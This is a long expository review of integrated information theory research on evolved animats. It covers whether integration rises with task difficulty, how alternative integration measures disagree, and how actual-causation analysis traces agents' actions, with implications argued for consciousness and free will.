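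One of the seven had been integrated earlier. Its fitness and Φ first rose together at generation 9,216, but by generation 13,824 its Φ had dropped back to zero and its fitness had jumped. In another line, the animat got 87.5% of trials right for more than 40,000 generations with one mechanism and no complex, then developed a complex at generation 51,712 and reached 100% at the next sampled generation. Taken separately, the two lines suggest opposite conclusions about whether integration helps.

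In Task 2, six of the 22 perfect lines had no integration, and five of those six had the same two-unit wiring as in Task 1. Integrated lines therefore made up 6 of the 13 perfect lines in Task 1 and 16 of the 22 in Task 2. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the numbers are small. If the true shares were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in nine.

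The results for Task 4 are the best evidence that integration is needed. All eight lines that exceeded 90% fitness had a complex, while the best brain without one reached 89.8%. But the sample is again small. If integrated brains were only as common among good solvers of Task 4 as among perfect solvers of Task 2, eight out of eight would still occur about 8% of the time. Albantakis and colleagues accept that four non-integrated hidden units might be able to solve Task 4. No line found such a solution in 60,000 generations, so if one exists, it is hard to evolve.

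All these counts use IIT 3.0 to determine which brains have zero integrated information. IIT 4.0 can assign integrated information to a single unit that feeds back to itself, so the two-unit brains might score above zero under that version, but they would still lack a complex that spans several units.

### Fewer sensors, new blocks and other animats

An animat with poorer senses has to remember more to do the same task. Albantakis and colleagues therefore evolved another 50 lines on Task 1 with one sensor permanently off. Mean fitness fell to 82.8%, while Φ and the number of mechanisms both rose well above the two-sensor level, to about where they were in Task 4. Because the task hadn't changed, this result supports the memory hypothesis. But of the four lines that got 126 of 128 trials right, one did so without an integrated complex.

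With one motor off, the animats again evolved larger complexes and higher Φ, but none got more than 112 trials right. In the noise experiment, each sensor had a 1% chance of flipping at every step. The researchers expected the animats to evolve some way of compensating, but on average their brains were no more integrated than those evolved without noise. The 20 lines that coped best with noise had more mechanisms in the whole brain (p = 0.008), but the increases in the size of the complex and in its number of mechanisms were not statistically significant. Comparing only the 20 best lines is also a weaker test than comparing all 50.

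The study had also suggested that integrated brains should adapt better when circumstances change. *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015) tested this in animats that had adapted perfectly to a task within 30,000 generations, some integrated and some not. The animats then faced blocks of new sizes, with rules that were congruent with the old ones, neutral, or reversed. When the rules were congruent, the fitness of the integrated animats dropped less, recovered faster and was still higher 30,000 generations later. This result is suggestive at most, because the paper is a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes and reports no outcome for neutral or reversed rules. Reversed rules would be a harder test of flexibility.

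Other animats can also make an environment more complex. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis, 2020), animats travelled between two rooms through a gate. An animat earned a point for each crossing and lost 0.075 for bumping into another. Groups ranged from one animat to 72, all with the same genome, and each condition had 30 runs of 10,000 generations. Average Φ was highest in groups of 36 and in groups whose size varied at random during evolution. Both had significantly higher Φ than solitary animats, which had no others to avoid, but most of the other differences between group sizes were not significant.

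The clearest result in the group study is that animats can adapt well without integration. Animats with sensors on three sides, instead of only in front, evolved the highest fitness in the groups and coped best with changes in group size, but in most runs their Φ was zero. Their sensors gave them enough information that they needed little memory.

Removing sensors raised integration in block-catching but not here. Animats that could not sense each other, or could not tell each other from walls, had low Φ and low fitness. Fischer and colleagues think that these animats never developed the structure needed to do the task. Poor senses seem to favour integration only if memory can make up for what the senses miss and there is enough time for that ability to evolve.

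### Does integration save units?

Albantakis and colleagues explain their results by arguing that integration is economical. An integrated brain can fit more functions into the same number of units because combinations of its hidden units can serve as mechanisms alongside the single units. It can also remember more because its hidden units act on one another.

Task 4 offers some support for this. The best brain with only two hidden units got 93.8% of trials right and, like all brains that scored above 90%, was integrated. It beat every non-integrated brain, including those that could use up to four hidden units, so loops between units clearly helped.

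It is less clear that they provided extra functions. A brain without a complex can also have mechanisms made of several units, and the table shows that in every task fitness tracked the number of mechanisms in the whole brain more closely than Φ. The study also didn't test whether a particular joint mechanism helps an animat catch blocks. A simpler explanation is that selection favours feedback between units because hard tasks need memory, and a few units can hold more memory with feedback. Positive Φ would then be a side effect, since it requires feedback. The experiments don't decide between the two explanations, because the animats with more joint mechanisms usually had more feedback loops as well.

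Integrated solutions may also outnumber those without integration. Over all generations and lines, the perfect animats with positive Φ in Task 1 had 341 different transition matrices and 332 patterns of behaviour, while those with zero Φ had 60 matrices and 44 patterns. In Task 2, the perfect animats with positive Φ had 920 matrices and those with zero Φ had 235. Evolution is more likely to find the more numerous kind of solution, even if both kinds work equally well. Albantakis and colleagues call this a probabilistic selective advantage, but it doesn't make any individual animat better at catching blocks. Their other suggestion, that a varied population should cope better with change, would be a real advantage, and the evidence for it comes from the 2015 abstract.

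All of this depends on the cap of four hidden units. According to the 2014 paper, a brain with zero Φ could solve any task if it had enough units and time steps. The simulation lets an animat use up to four hidden units without penalty and never allows a fifth. In real nervous systems, every neuron and connection uses energy, so it is reasonable to assume that animals' brains are limited too, but nobody knows whether those limits resemble the animats' cap.

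Raising the cap on hidden units could test whether non-integrated solutions become more common. Fischer and colleagues raised it from four to eight, but they could not compute Φ for the larger brains, so the experiment doesn't show whether integration declined. Fitness did not improve, perhaps because larger brains give evolution more possibilities to search through.

The question could be partly answered without computing Φ. Integration requires a group of units that can all reach one another, and checking a wiring diagram for such a group is quick even in large networks. Counting the successful brains that lack one would give a minimum for how many brains succeed without integration. Fischer and colleagues recommend that future studies use a related measure, the size of the largest such group, as a proxy for integration.

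### Could drift explain the increase?

An increase in integration over time is, by itself, weak evidence that adaptation favors integration. The block-catching animats start with no connections, so their Φ starts at zero. Since Φ can't be negative, any change from zero must raise the average, even if mutations rewire the brains at random.

Joshi and colleagues ran two controls in the maze in which they chose each generation's parents at random. In the first, they did this from the start, and the animats never evolved significant fitness. In the second, they first let 64 populations evolve normally for 45,000 generations, by which time the best animat had reached 91% fitness and the highest integrated information was 1.57 bits. Within 1,000 generations of the switch to random selection, the best fitness had fallen to 0.03%, and the corresponding integrated information was 0.12 bits.

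The controls show that mutation alone does not build or preserve integrated brains, so integration depends on selection for performance. But they don't establish that selection favours an integrated brain over a non-integrated one that performs equally well. Random selection destroys everything a brain has evolved, so almost any measure of organisation would collapse along with fitness.

The 2014 animats that reached perfect fitness come close to an experiment that holds fitness constant and lets everything else drift, because mutations could still change their wiring without lowering their fitness. Lineages with a perfect solution, whether integrated or not, rarely switched to the other kind. In Task 1, therefore, whether an animat ended up integrated seems to have depended mostly on which kind of solution its ancestors found first.

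Drift is less of a concern when comparing tasks. Evolution starts from the same empty brains and uses the same mutation rates in all four tasks, so drift alone should not make Φ higher in Task 4 than in Task 1. Some feature of the tasks must be responsible, most plausibly memory.

### From integrated brains to the evolution of consciousness

The animat results also appear in an argument about why consciousness evolved. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, say that IIT takes no position on the function of experience as such, but that it can explain why experience evolved. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

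1. If an environment is complex and units are limited, natural selection favours integrated brains.
2. Animals evolved in such environments, with limited numbers of neurons and connections.
3. Consciousness is identical with integrated information of the right kind.

It follows that natural selection favoured conscious animals.

The simulations bear only on the first of these claims, and they support a more modest version of it, that integration becomes more common as memory demands grow in brains with very few units. Tononi and Koch say the maze studies show a "monotonic relationship" in which better-adapted animats have more integrated information. That fits the lower edge of Joshi's data, but not the individual animats above it, many of which had more integrated information than fitter ones. In block-catching, slightly more than half of the perfect lines in Task 1 were not integrated.

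IIT identifies consciousness with integrated information, and no animat experiment tests that claim. If the fittest animats had all been feed-forward, IIT's supporters could have kept the claim and concluded that consciousness is not especially useful. The evolutionary argument may interest people who already accept IIT, because it fills a gap in the theory, but it gives others no reason to accept IIT.

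Even if consciousness is identical to integrated information, selection acts on how animals behave and on the resources their brains use. Tononi and Koch point out that a feed-forward network, which has zero Φ, can reproduce the behaviour of a network with feedback, up to some limit on the number of time steps. But it generally needs many more units. So if their account is right, consciousness evolved because integrated brains can produce complicated behaviour with fewer units, and an animal with enough neurons could have behaved the same way without being conscious.

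The human brain complicates the appeal to economy. According to Tononi and Koch, 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which they describe as a collection of small modules that work largely independently and contribute little or nothing to consciousness. If they are right, natural selection produced a brain with most of its neurons in a structure that is hardly integrated.

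## Studies that compare several measures in the same agents

The maze and block-catching experiments found correlations between fitness and particular measures of integration. Such a correlation is weak evidence about integration in general if other reasonable measures conflict with the one used, so several studies have computed many measures on the same small networks. Because every connection in these networks is known, missing data can't explain a disagreement, and it must come from how the measures are defined.

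*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies measures of integrated information by how they split the system, which probability distributions they compare, and how they measure the difference. These choices have five, twelve and seven options respectively, which gives 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties leaves only a handful, some of which are identical.

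### Correlated inputs can look like integration

Researchers developed many of the alternatives because they could rarely compute IIT's own measure for biological systems. As Barrett and Seth (2011) explain in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, the measure that IIT used at the time applied only to systems with discrete states whose next state depends only on the present one. Such systems are unusual in biology. These alternatives take their probabilities from recorded activity.

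Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures of this kind on simulated networks of two and eight units. These networks are not animats, since they have no sensors, motors or task. Each unit's next value is a weighted sum of the present values plus random noise:

*X* (next) = *A* · *X* (now) + noise

*A* contains the connection strengths. The noise that reaches different units can be correlated, as if it came partly from a common source. The team looked for measures that rise as stronger connections make the units affect one another more, and fall as shared noise makes the units more alike. The table shows how the measures responded to shared noise in the two-unit network and what they mostly reflected across all the tests.

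| Measure | What it calculates | As shared noise increases (two units) | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | information about the past that is lost by splitting the system | falls and becomes negative | erratic |
| Stochastic interaction | uncertainty about the past that is gained by splitting it | rises without limit | shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | information about the future that only the parts together provide | falls to zero | both integration and separateness |
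| Decoder-based | accuracy lost by ignoring links between parts when decoding the past | falls to zero | both |
| Geometric | distance to the nearest system without those links | no change | connection strength |
| Causal density | average flow of information between pairs of units | falls to zero | both |

The result for stochastic interaction matters for the animat research because the maze experiments used the same formula. For example, two unconnected sensors might always have the same reading, on or off at random at each step. Neither sensor's present reading gives any information about its previous one, so the uncertainty about the past is one bit for each sensor and two in total. But the pair can only have been in state 00 or 11, so the uncertainty about their joint past is one bit. The measure is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit, although neither sensor affects the other. The whole-minus-sum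 measure gives zero for the same sensors.

The maze animats' complexes usually consisted of sensors and motors, and three of the sensors faced the same wall. Some of the measured integration may therefore have come from the layout of the maze and not from connections in the brain. This remains a suspicion, because Mediano and colleagues tested neither mazes nor binary units, but it is a reason to give more weight to the block-catching results, which came from perturbing the network.

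The measures agreed more closely on how the networks ranked than on their values. The team compared six eight-unit networks with different wiring, the same overall connection strength and no shared noise. The fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures. A one-way ring scored highest on four and second highest on the other two. However, the ring scored lowest on a common index of structural complexity, which is high when units form clusters but are still only a few steps apart. The ranking depended on connection strength. With weaker connections, two networks that a genetic algorithm had optimised for the whole-minus-sum measure scored higher than the ring on that measure.

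Mediano and colleagues recommend developing integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density further. They did not test IIT 3.0's Φ, so their study can't show which of the six measures is closest to it, and they warn against treating any of the six as an approximation of Φ. They also used the same cuts for every measure, always dividing the units into equal halves. The measures' inventors chose cuts in different ways, so the measures could differ even more from one another when calculated by their original methods.

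### Counting states instead of calculating Φ

A substitute for Φ would be useful if it were much easier to compute. In *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016) tested whether one can estimate Φ from the variety of states a network can enter. They evolved 56 animats, half with four hidden units and half with three. The animats had no task. Their fitness was the Φ, under IIT 3.0, of the state their network entered most often.

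After setting each brain into every possible state, the researchers calculated two measures of state differentiation for the hidden units:

D₁ = the number of states that can follow some other state or themselves

D₂ = Σᵢ *uᵢ*(1 − *uᵢ*)

where *uᵢ* is the probability that unit *i* turns on when its inputs are random. D₁ counts the reachable states, and D₂ reflects how much they differ. If two units copy each other, they can reach all four states, so D₁ = 4, and each turns on half the time, so D₂ = 0.5. If each unit instead turns on only when both were on, the pair can reach only 00 and 11. D₁ is then 2 and D₂ is 0.375. Neither calculation requires any cuts.

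After adjusting for the number of hidden units, average Φ had a correlation of 0.668 with D₁ and 0.452 with D₂, so D₁ accounts for about 45% of the variation in average Φ and D₂ for about 20%. These correlations might be strong enough for comparing groups of animats, but either measure would give a poor estimate of average Φ for a single animat.

Marshall and colleagues also proved an upper limit on average Φ for a network of *n* units:

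average Φ ≤ (2ⁿ − 1) · (*n*/2) · (*n* · D₁/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2D₂)

So a very high average Φ requires high differentiation, but high differentiation doesn't guarantee high Φ, since a network of pure noise can visit every state and still have zero Φ. For small animats, the limit is very loose. With four hidden units, the limit is 120 at the greatest possible differentiation, and still 3.75 for a network that always goes to the same state and therefore has no integrated information. The median animat with four hidden units had an average Φ of only 1.434, so the theorem can't explain the correlation.

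The correlation is an empirical result about animats that evolved specifically to be integrated. It would probably be weaker among animats that evolved to catch blocks, because many of the best ones had no integration even when their states were varied.

Researchers can't set every neuron in a living brain as they like, so the team also tried stimulating the 46 animats whose brains received input from their sensors. They fed these animats 4,608 steps of random input and counted the resulting states. The correlations with average Φ fell to 0.519 for D₁ and 0.334 for D₂. Neither the variety of the sensor readings nor the statistical dependence between sensors and motors was significantly related to Φ.

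### What depends on the task and what depends on the wiring

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared measures of autonomy, which is roughly how far a system determines its own states and actions. The animats had to follow a path, turning left or right where they met a symbol. In the easiest version, each symbol always had the same meaning. In two harder versions, one with two symbols and one with four, the meanings changed at random between trials, so an animat could do well by working them out and remembering them. Of 150 evolution runs, 97 ended with an animat that completed every path, and the study analysed those.

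All 97 animats could perform the task, but their wiring differed. Some had no loops between hidden units and others had loops linking all four, and both types of network evolved in every version of the task. A measure that varies among animats that succeed at the same task must depend on more than success.

One measure of autonomy is the uncertainty that remains about the hidden units and motors when the last four sensor readings are known. When Albantakis calculated it from recorded behaviour, it was about zero in the easy version and about one bit in both harder versions, and it varied very little between animats on the same task. She suggests this bit is the animat's memory of what a symbol means. But when she calculated the measure from perturbations, it varied a lot between animats on the same task.

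The values from recorded activity and from perturbation had an overall correlation of 0.70. Much of that correlation probably comes from differences between tasks, because the recorded values hardly varied within a task. It doesn't show that the two methods would rank animats on the same task in the same order. For another measure, based on how well a record of the network's activity can be compressed, switching from recorded activity to perturbation reversed the order of the three tasks.

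The study also found no clear correlation between Φ and informational closure, which is high when little information flows from the sensors into the rest of the brain. This makes sense because two separate modules can be as closed to the environment as one unified system, but their Φ as a pair is zero. The hidden units' share in causing the motors' states didn't correlate with the other measures of autonomy either.

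The disagreement is partly about what autonomy means. The one bit of "autonomous" information probably came from the environment earlier in the trial, and it might disappear if the calculation included older sensor readings. Someone who thinks autonomy means freedom from outside influence would therefore discount it. Albantakis objects to completely discounting memory, because memory frees an animat from simply reacting to the present.

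An agent's body also affects how much integration its controller needs. Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, simulated two-wheeled robots that had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. Each had two sensors, two controller units and two units for its wheels. The researchers varied the sensors' length and calculated an optimal behavior for each length, so the robots did not have to learn or evolve.

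Langer and Ay measured integrated information in robots' controllers and morphological computation, which is the work that the body's interaction with its surroundings saves the controller. The more the robots could rely on their bodies, the less integration they needed. This agrees with Fischer and colleagues' finding that animats with sensors on three sides usually had zero Φ. But Langer and Ay found the same trade-off in robots whose controllers had no influence on what they did. A controller can therefore be integrated without contributing to behaviour, so finding out whether it contributes also requires measuring the information flowing into and out of it.

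### Prediction and integration

Other researchers have compared integrated information with quantities from the free energy principle. According to this principle, living systems keep the surprisal of their sensory input low. Surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the input, so unlikely inputs have high surprisal. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, calculated from an agent's internal model of the world.

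In *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023) extended an earlier study of animat evolution that had related IIT's measures to fitness. They found that integrated information (Φ) fluctuates with surprisal. Albantakis, a co-author, cites the work as an initial attempt to relate theories of consciousness through toy models. However, an animat's Φ depends on the present state of its brain, which its sensors help to determine. Φ and surprisal could therefore vary together only because both depend on the same input, even if integration doesn't help the animat to predict anything.

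*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* examined agents that learn an internal model of their environment and use it to choose actions. The models had two, three or four binary units, and the researchers trained 1,000 agents for each model size to avoid the walls of a racetrack. Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher integrated information, and this relationship was stronger in larger models.

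With four units, it was strong for Φ_T, which adds up how much each unit's next state depends on the other units, and weaker for the measures from IIT 3.0 and 4.0. The team also compared the IIT measures with surprisal state by state. The correlations were between 0 and about −0.3 for IIT 3.0's Φ, between 0 and −0.2 for IIT 4.0's Φ, and close to zero for φₛ, the quantity that IIT 4.0 uses to identify a complex.

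A general measure of statistical dependence was also strongly related to free energy, so the result may have little to do with integration in IIT's sense. Low free energy does not mean that an agent is good at its task. In agents with four units, the rank correlation between free energy and success at avoiding walls was only −0.07, or −0.27 after the researchers removed agents with success rates below 2%.

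Another problem with applying these results to IIT is that the researchers calculated integrated information for the agent's model of the world, whereas IIT is about the physical system that runs that model. They conclude that free energy seems to be related to information integration, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as IIT defines it.

Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, gives an exact example showing that the two quantities are not equivalent. The example compares two networks of three binary units, in which each unit copies one unit with 75% accuracy. In one network, the three units form a ring. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. If all three units are on, each has a 75% chance of being on at the next step, whichever unit it copies. From this state, the two networks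 therefore have the same probabilities for every possible next state.

They also have the same expected free energy, which measures how far a predicted future is from a preferred one, plus how ambiguous the observations will be. If the agent would see the state perfectly and has no preference between states, this comes to

3 × (1 − 0.811) ≈ 0.566 bits

where 0.811 is the uncertainty, in bits, about each unit's next state. But the ring has

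φₛ = 2 × 0.75³ × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.494

and the other network has a φₛ of zero, because no signal passes between the pair and the third unit.

So no formula could calculate φₛ from this expected free energy alone, or even from the full set of predictions from this one state. The example doesn't show whether the two quantities are correlated in real agents, and Tanabe doesn't claim that it does. His networks have no task, take no actions and learn nothing. Their predictions can differ when they start from other states, which is why perturbing a network reveals connections that a single prediction does not.

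The score of zero also applies only to the three units taken together. The two units that copy each other have a φₛ of 0.658 on their own, which is higher than the ring's. Under IIT's exclusion rule, the network that scores zero as a whole therefore contains the more integrated complex, so the two networks would swap order if complexes were compared instead of whole networks.

### Do the disagreements matter for consciousness?

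Some of the measures agree with one another. In the path-following animats, the total φ of all mechanisms correlated at 0.80 with the size of the largest group of units that could all reach one another. In the active-inference agents, both IIT 3.0's Φ and φₛ correlated with IIT 4.0's Φ. Agreement is weaker between measures that use recorded activity and measures that use perturbation. Mediano and colleagues found large differences even among measures that use recorded activity.

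Most of these disagreements concern substitutes for Φ, the measure that IIT proposes, so they don't count against the theory. They do limit what researchers can infer from a substitute. For example, a correlation between fitness and stochastic interaction is weak evidence that fitness correlates with Φ.

Disagreements between versions of IIT are more serious. Tanabe used a 2026 refinement of IIT 4.0, which adds a rule that φₛ cannot exceed −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the next state that the system specifies. In a deterministic network, that state is certain, so φₛ can be at most −log₂ 1 = 0. Two units that copy each other perfectly therefore have a φₛ of 0 under the refinement, compared with 2 under the 2023 version.

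The same should be true of the animats in the block-catching and path-following studies, which had deterministic gates. With the sensors held fixed, their next hidden state is certain, so they would have no complex under the refinement. Because IIT identifies conscious systems with complexes, the two versions differ on whether such an animat could be conscious. More data from the animat wouldn't resolve this, since both calculations start from the same complete transition matrix.

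## Tracing what caused an agent's action

Integrated information depends on how the units of a brain in a given state could affect one another. It doesn't identify which units made the animat step left at a particular moment. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between general causation (smoking causes cancer) and actual causation (smoking caused this patient's cancer).

Recording everything that happens in a network isn't enough to find an actual cause. *What Caused What?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, a neural network that beat human champions at the board game Go. Engineers can record all its parameters and states and still not know which features of the board led to a particular move. The paper proposes a method for finding such causes in any network with a known transition probability matrix.

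### Candidate causes and their strength

The method analyses one transition, from the state a network was in to the state it entered next. Researchers choose an event in the later state, such as a motor being on, and treat every set of units in the earlier state as a candidate cause. For each candidate, they calculate how much the event raises the probability that those units were in the states they were actually in:

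log₂ [ π(*x* before | *y* now) ÷ π(*x* before) ]

Here *y* is the event, *x* is the candidate and π is the cause repertoire from IIT, in which all earlier states start out equally likely. If the event makes a candidate less probable, that candidate can't be the event's cause.

When the event involves several units, researchers also check that it isn't just several separate events with separate causes. They cut it into parts, link each part to its own share of the earlier units, and recalculate. Causal strength is the loss from the least damaging cut:

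α(*x*, *y*) = min over cuts of log₂ [ π(*x* before | *y* now) ÷ π(*x* before | *y* now) after the cut ]

For a single unit, the only possible cut severs it from the candidate entirely, so α equals the value from the simpler formula.

The actual cause is the candidate with the highest α. If a set of units ties with a larger set that contains it, the smaller one is the cause. If none of the tied sets contains another, the cause is undetermined between them. An event may have no cause in the network. For example, if a noisy unit usually copies its input but does the opposite, the input made that event less likely and so didn't cause it.

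An AND gate with inputs A and B is small enough to work through by hand. The table shows one case where the gate is on and one where it is off.

| What happened | Candidate cause | Probability before → after learning the gate's state | Strength in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on, B on, gate on | A on | 1/2 → 1 | 1 |
| | B on | 1/2 → 1 | 1 |
| | A and B both on | 1/4 → 1 | log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 |
| A off, B on, gate off | A off | 1/2 → 2/3 | log₂((2/3) ÷ (1/2)) = 0.415 |
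| | B on | 1/2 → 1/3 | −0.585 |
| | A off and B on | 1/4 → 1/3 | 0.415 |

When the gate is on, the cause is both inputs being on. When it is off, the inputs could have been in any of three states (00, 01 or 10), and A was off in two of them. A being off and the state of the pair are equally strong as causes, so the smaller set, A alone, is taken as the cause. This cause is much weaker than the cause of the gate being on, because most input states turn the gate off.

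The cause of an event depends on the mechanism as well as on the observed states, so the states alone may not identify it. Suppose a gate turns on when both of its inputs are on. If it is an OR gate, the cause is one input or the other, with a strength of 0.415 bits, and because the inputs are symmetric, which one is undetermined. If the gate instead turns on whenever its inputs match, the cause is both inputs together, with a strength of 1 bit.

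A joint event can have a cause of its own, in addition to the causes of its parts. Suppose an OR gate and an AND gate share the inputs A, which is on, and B, which is off. The OR gate turns on and the AND gate stays off. Only two input states could produce this result, so the actual one, 10, has a probability of 1/2. The cut that lowers this probability least links the OR gate only to A and the AND gate only to B, which reduces it to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The joint event therefore has its own cause, with a strength of log₂((1/2) ÷ (4/9)), or 0.17 bits. If the gates had separate inputs, it would not.

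Researchers can run the same search forwards to find an event's actual effect, but the two searches don't always give matching results. For example, when the AND gate turns on, A being on has an effect by itself because it raises the gate's chance of turning on from 1/4 to 1/2, although it isn't by itself the cause of the gate turning on.

Albantakis and colleagues defend weighting earlier states equally. They argue that the cause of an event should depend on what happened and on the mechanisms involved, not on how common such events are.

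### A case where definitions disagree

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential alternative definition of an actual cause. According to Albantakis and colleagues, a cause in the modified version of this definition is roughly a set of variables that would have to change for the outcome to change.

Suppose four people vote on a motion that needs three yes votes to pass, and all four vote yes. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, any two of the voters are a cause, because the motion would have failed if both had voted no. Under the account of Albantakis and colleagues, the cause is three of the voters, though which three is undetermined. Five voting patterns pass the motion, and any given three voters all vote yes in two of them. The causal strength of three voters is log₂((2/5) ÷ (1/8)), or 1.68 bits, compared with 1.26 for two voters. All four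 voters together also score 1.68, but when strengths are equal, the smaller set counts as the cause.

The pair has just enough votes to have blocked the motion, while the trio has just enough to guarantee that it passed. Someone assigning blame might reasonably care more about who could have stopped it. Albantakis and colleagues say they aim for consistency and explanatory power more than agreement with intuition. Experiments on the network can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on what every combination of votes would do. So the number of units reported to have caused an animat's action depends partly on the definition of a cause.

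### Animats with different tasks and senses

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, applied the method of Albantakis and colleagues to block-catching animats. They expected hidden units to contribute more to an animat's actions when its task was hard relative to its senses. To test this, they evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

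| Condition | Catch | Avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | size 1 | size 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | size 1 | size 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |
| Harder task | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |

Few one-sensor populations did well, so the main analysis uses only the 11 that scored above 80%, but includes all 50 from each of the other conditions. Leaving out the less fit animats affected every measure of the causal chains.

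For each action, Juel and colleagues looked for the cause of the left motor's state, the cause of the right motor's state, and any further cause of their joint state. In one example, an animat moves right, with its left motor off and its right motor on. The left motor is off because one sensor and hidden unit D were on, a causal link with a strength of 1.415 bits. The right motor is on because the same sensor was on and hidden units B and C were off, a link with a strength of 0.415 bits. The state of that sensor, B and C also caused the motors' joint state, which adds another 0.415 bits.

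The animat's other sensor also connects to both motors, but it isn't part of any of these causes. When the animat moves right again 17 steps later, that sensor contributes by being off. The two identical actions therefore have different causes. A wiring diagram wouldn't show this difference, because it shows only which units could affect an action.

To measure how far an action comes from within the agent, Juel and colleagues divide each cause's strength equally among its units. One of the two units that caused the left motor's state is hidden, so hidden units get half of that cause's 1.415 bits. Hidden units also get two thirds of each of the other two values, for a total of about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits. The equal split is only a convention, and the researchers didn't calculate a separate strength for the hidden units in each cause, because those units weren't the actual cause by themselves.

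They also traced the causes of causes. They took all the units that had contributed to an action, looked for the causes of those units' states one step earlier, and repeated this until only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps. The next table compares the other two conditions with the baseline.

| Compared with baseline | Direct causes | Chains of up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor: strength from sensors | lower | higher |
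| One sensor: strength from hidden units | higher | higher |
| One sensor: hidden units' share | higher | higher |
| Harder task: total strength | lower | higher |
| Harder task: strength from hidden units | lower | higher |
| Harder task: hidden units' share | similar | no significant increase |

Compared with the baseline, the direct causes also included more units in the harder task and fewer in the one-sensor condition. In both conditions, the chains lasted longer and were more varied.

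These results only partly support the prediction. Hidden units contributed more in the one-sensor animats by every measure, but in the harder task their direct contribution was weaker than in the baseline. Juel and colleagues suggest that direct causes reflect how much an action depends on context, because animats in the harder task must sort four block sizes with the same few movements. They think the chains mostly reflect memory, and both conditions require more memory than the baseline. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and three conditions aren't enough to separate the effects of memory and context.

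The strength of a chain is the sum over its steps, so a long chain of weak causes can have a higher total than a short chain of strong ones. This could help explain the change from lower to higher strength in the harder task.

Juel and colleagues found that the strength of the motors' direct causes differed between conditions, while the density of connections to the motors hardly did. This is their reply to another possible objection, that the causal analysis adds little because animats with more densely connected hidden units will naturally have longer chains. The finding supports their use of the method for direct causes, but it is a weaker defence of the results for chains, because the density of connections between hidden units and the measures of the chains both increased with the difficulty of the condition.

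### What "caused from within" leaves out

A hidden unit can cause an action and still be passing on an old sensor reading. Suppose a hidden unit turns on when a block passes overhead and then keeps itself on, and a motor copies it. The direct cause of the motor being on is entirely internal. Tracing the causes backwards leads to the same hidden unit at each earlier step, until the step when the block passed. If that was more than 15 steps ago, the analysis stops before reaching it and counts the whole chain as internal.

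The animats in this study are also deterministic, so an animat's wiring, starting state and sequence of sensor readings together determine everything it does. The hidden units' share therefore measures where the causes of an action were located shortly beforehand, not whether the action was independent of the environment.

Evolution doesn't appear in the causal chain because the calculation treats the animat's wiring as given. If an animat inherits a gate that switches its motor on regardless of its inputs, no earlier state makes a difference to the motor. Under this account, the motor's being on therefore has no actual cause, even though the inherited gate explains it.

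A further problem with tracing causes backwards is that a cause of a cause may not be a cause of the final result. Albantakis and colleagues discuss a story in which an assassin poisons a king's tea and a bodyguard gives the king an antidote. Suppose the bodyguard acted only because he saw the poison. The poison caused him to give the antidote, and the antidote caused the king to survive, but it would be odd to say that the poison caused the king to survive. Juel and colleagues leave open when a cause of a cause also counts as a cause of the result, so their chains are best read as a history of contributing states.

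The distinction between hidden units and sensors also differs from the one that is most important in IIT. In the talk *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, Albantakis calls an action a reflex if its cause lies outside the animat's main complex and autonomous if its cause lies inside. Juel and colleagues count all hidden units as internal, whether or not they belong to a complex. An animat that stores memories in two separate self-connected units can therefore get a high internal share, although under IIT 3.0 it has no complex that could cause its actions.

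### The claim about free will

The same method is part of an argument that people have free will in a full metaphysical sense. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, reason roughly as follows:

1. A person's experience is identical with the cause-effect structure of a complex in the brain, and it exists for itself, not just for an observer.
2. By IIT's exclusion rule, the same neurons can support only one such entity. While they support a person's experience, they do not also exist as entities of their own.
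3. Only what exists in this absolute sense can truly cause anything.
4. The alternatives a person considers, the person's reasons and the decision are all parts of the experience.

They conclude that a person's reasons cause the decision and the decision causes the action, while the neurons cause neither. But consciousness isn't enough for free will. A person must also be able to imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and carry out the decision. These abilities go well beyond what an animat needs to catch blocks.

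Tononi and colleagues propose to test part of this by comparing four ways a hand might move: a tendon reflex, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex, a spontaneous urge, and a considered choice about which charity should get a donation. They predict that the causal chain will start inside the main complex only for the urge and the choice, and that the choice will have the stronger cause. They also suggest reproducing simplified versions of the four cases in animats to check that the theory is self-consistent.

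Confirming these predictions would show that voluntary actions start in a particular, highly integrated part of the brain, but it wouldn't show that neurons cause nothing. Someone who thinks neurons do all the causing could accept the result and say that the neurons in that part of the brain caused the action.

The obvious objection is that neurons' mechanisms and inputs are enough to determine what happens next, so experiences and decisions seem to have no causal role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim is known for a general version of this argument, in which sufficient physical causes exclude higher-level ones.

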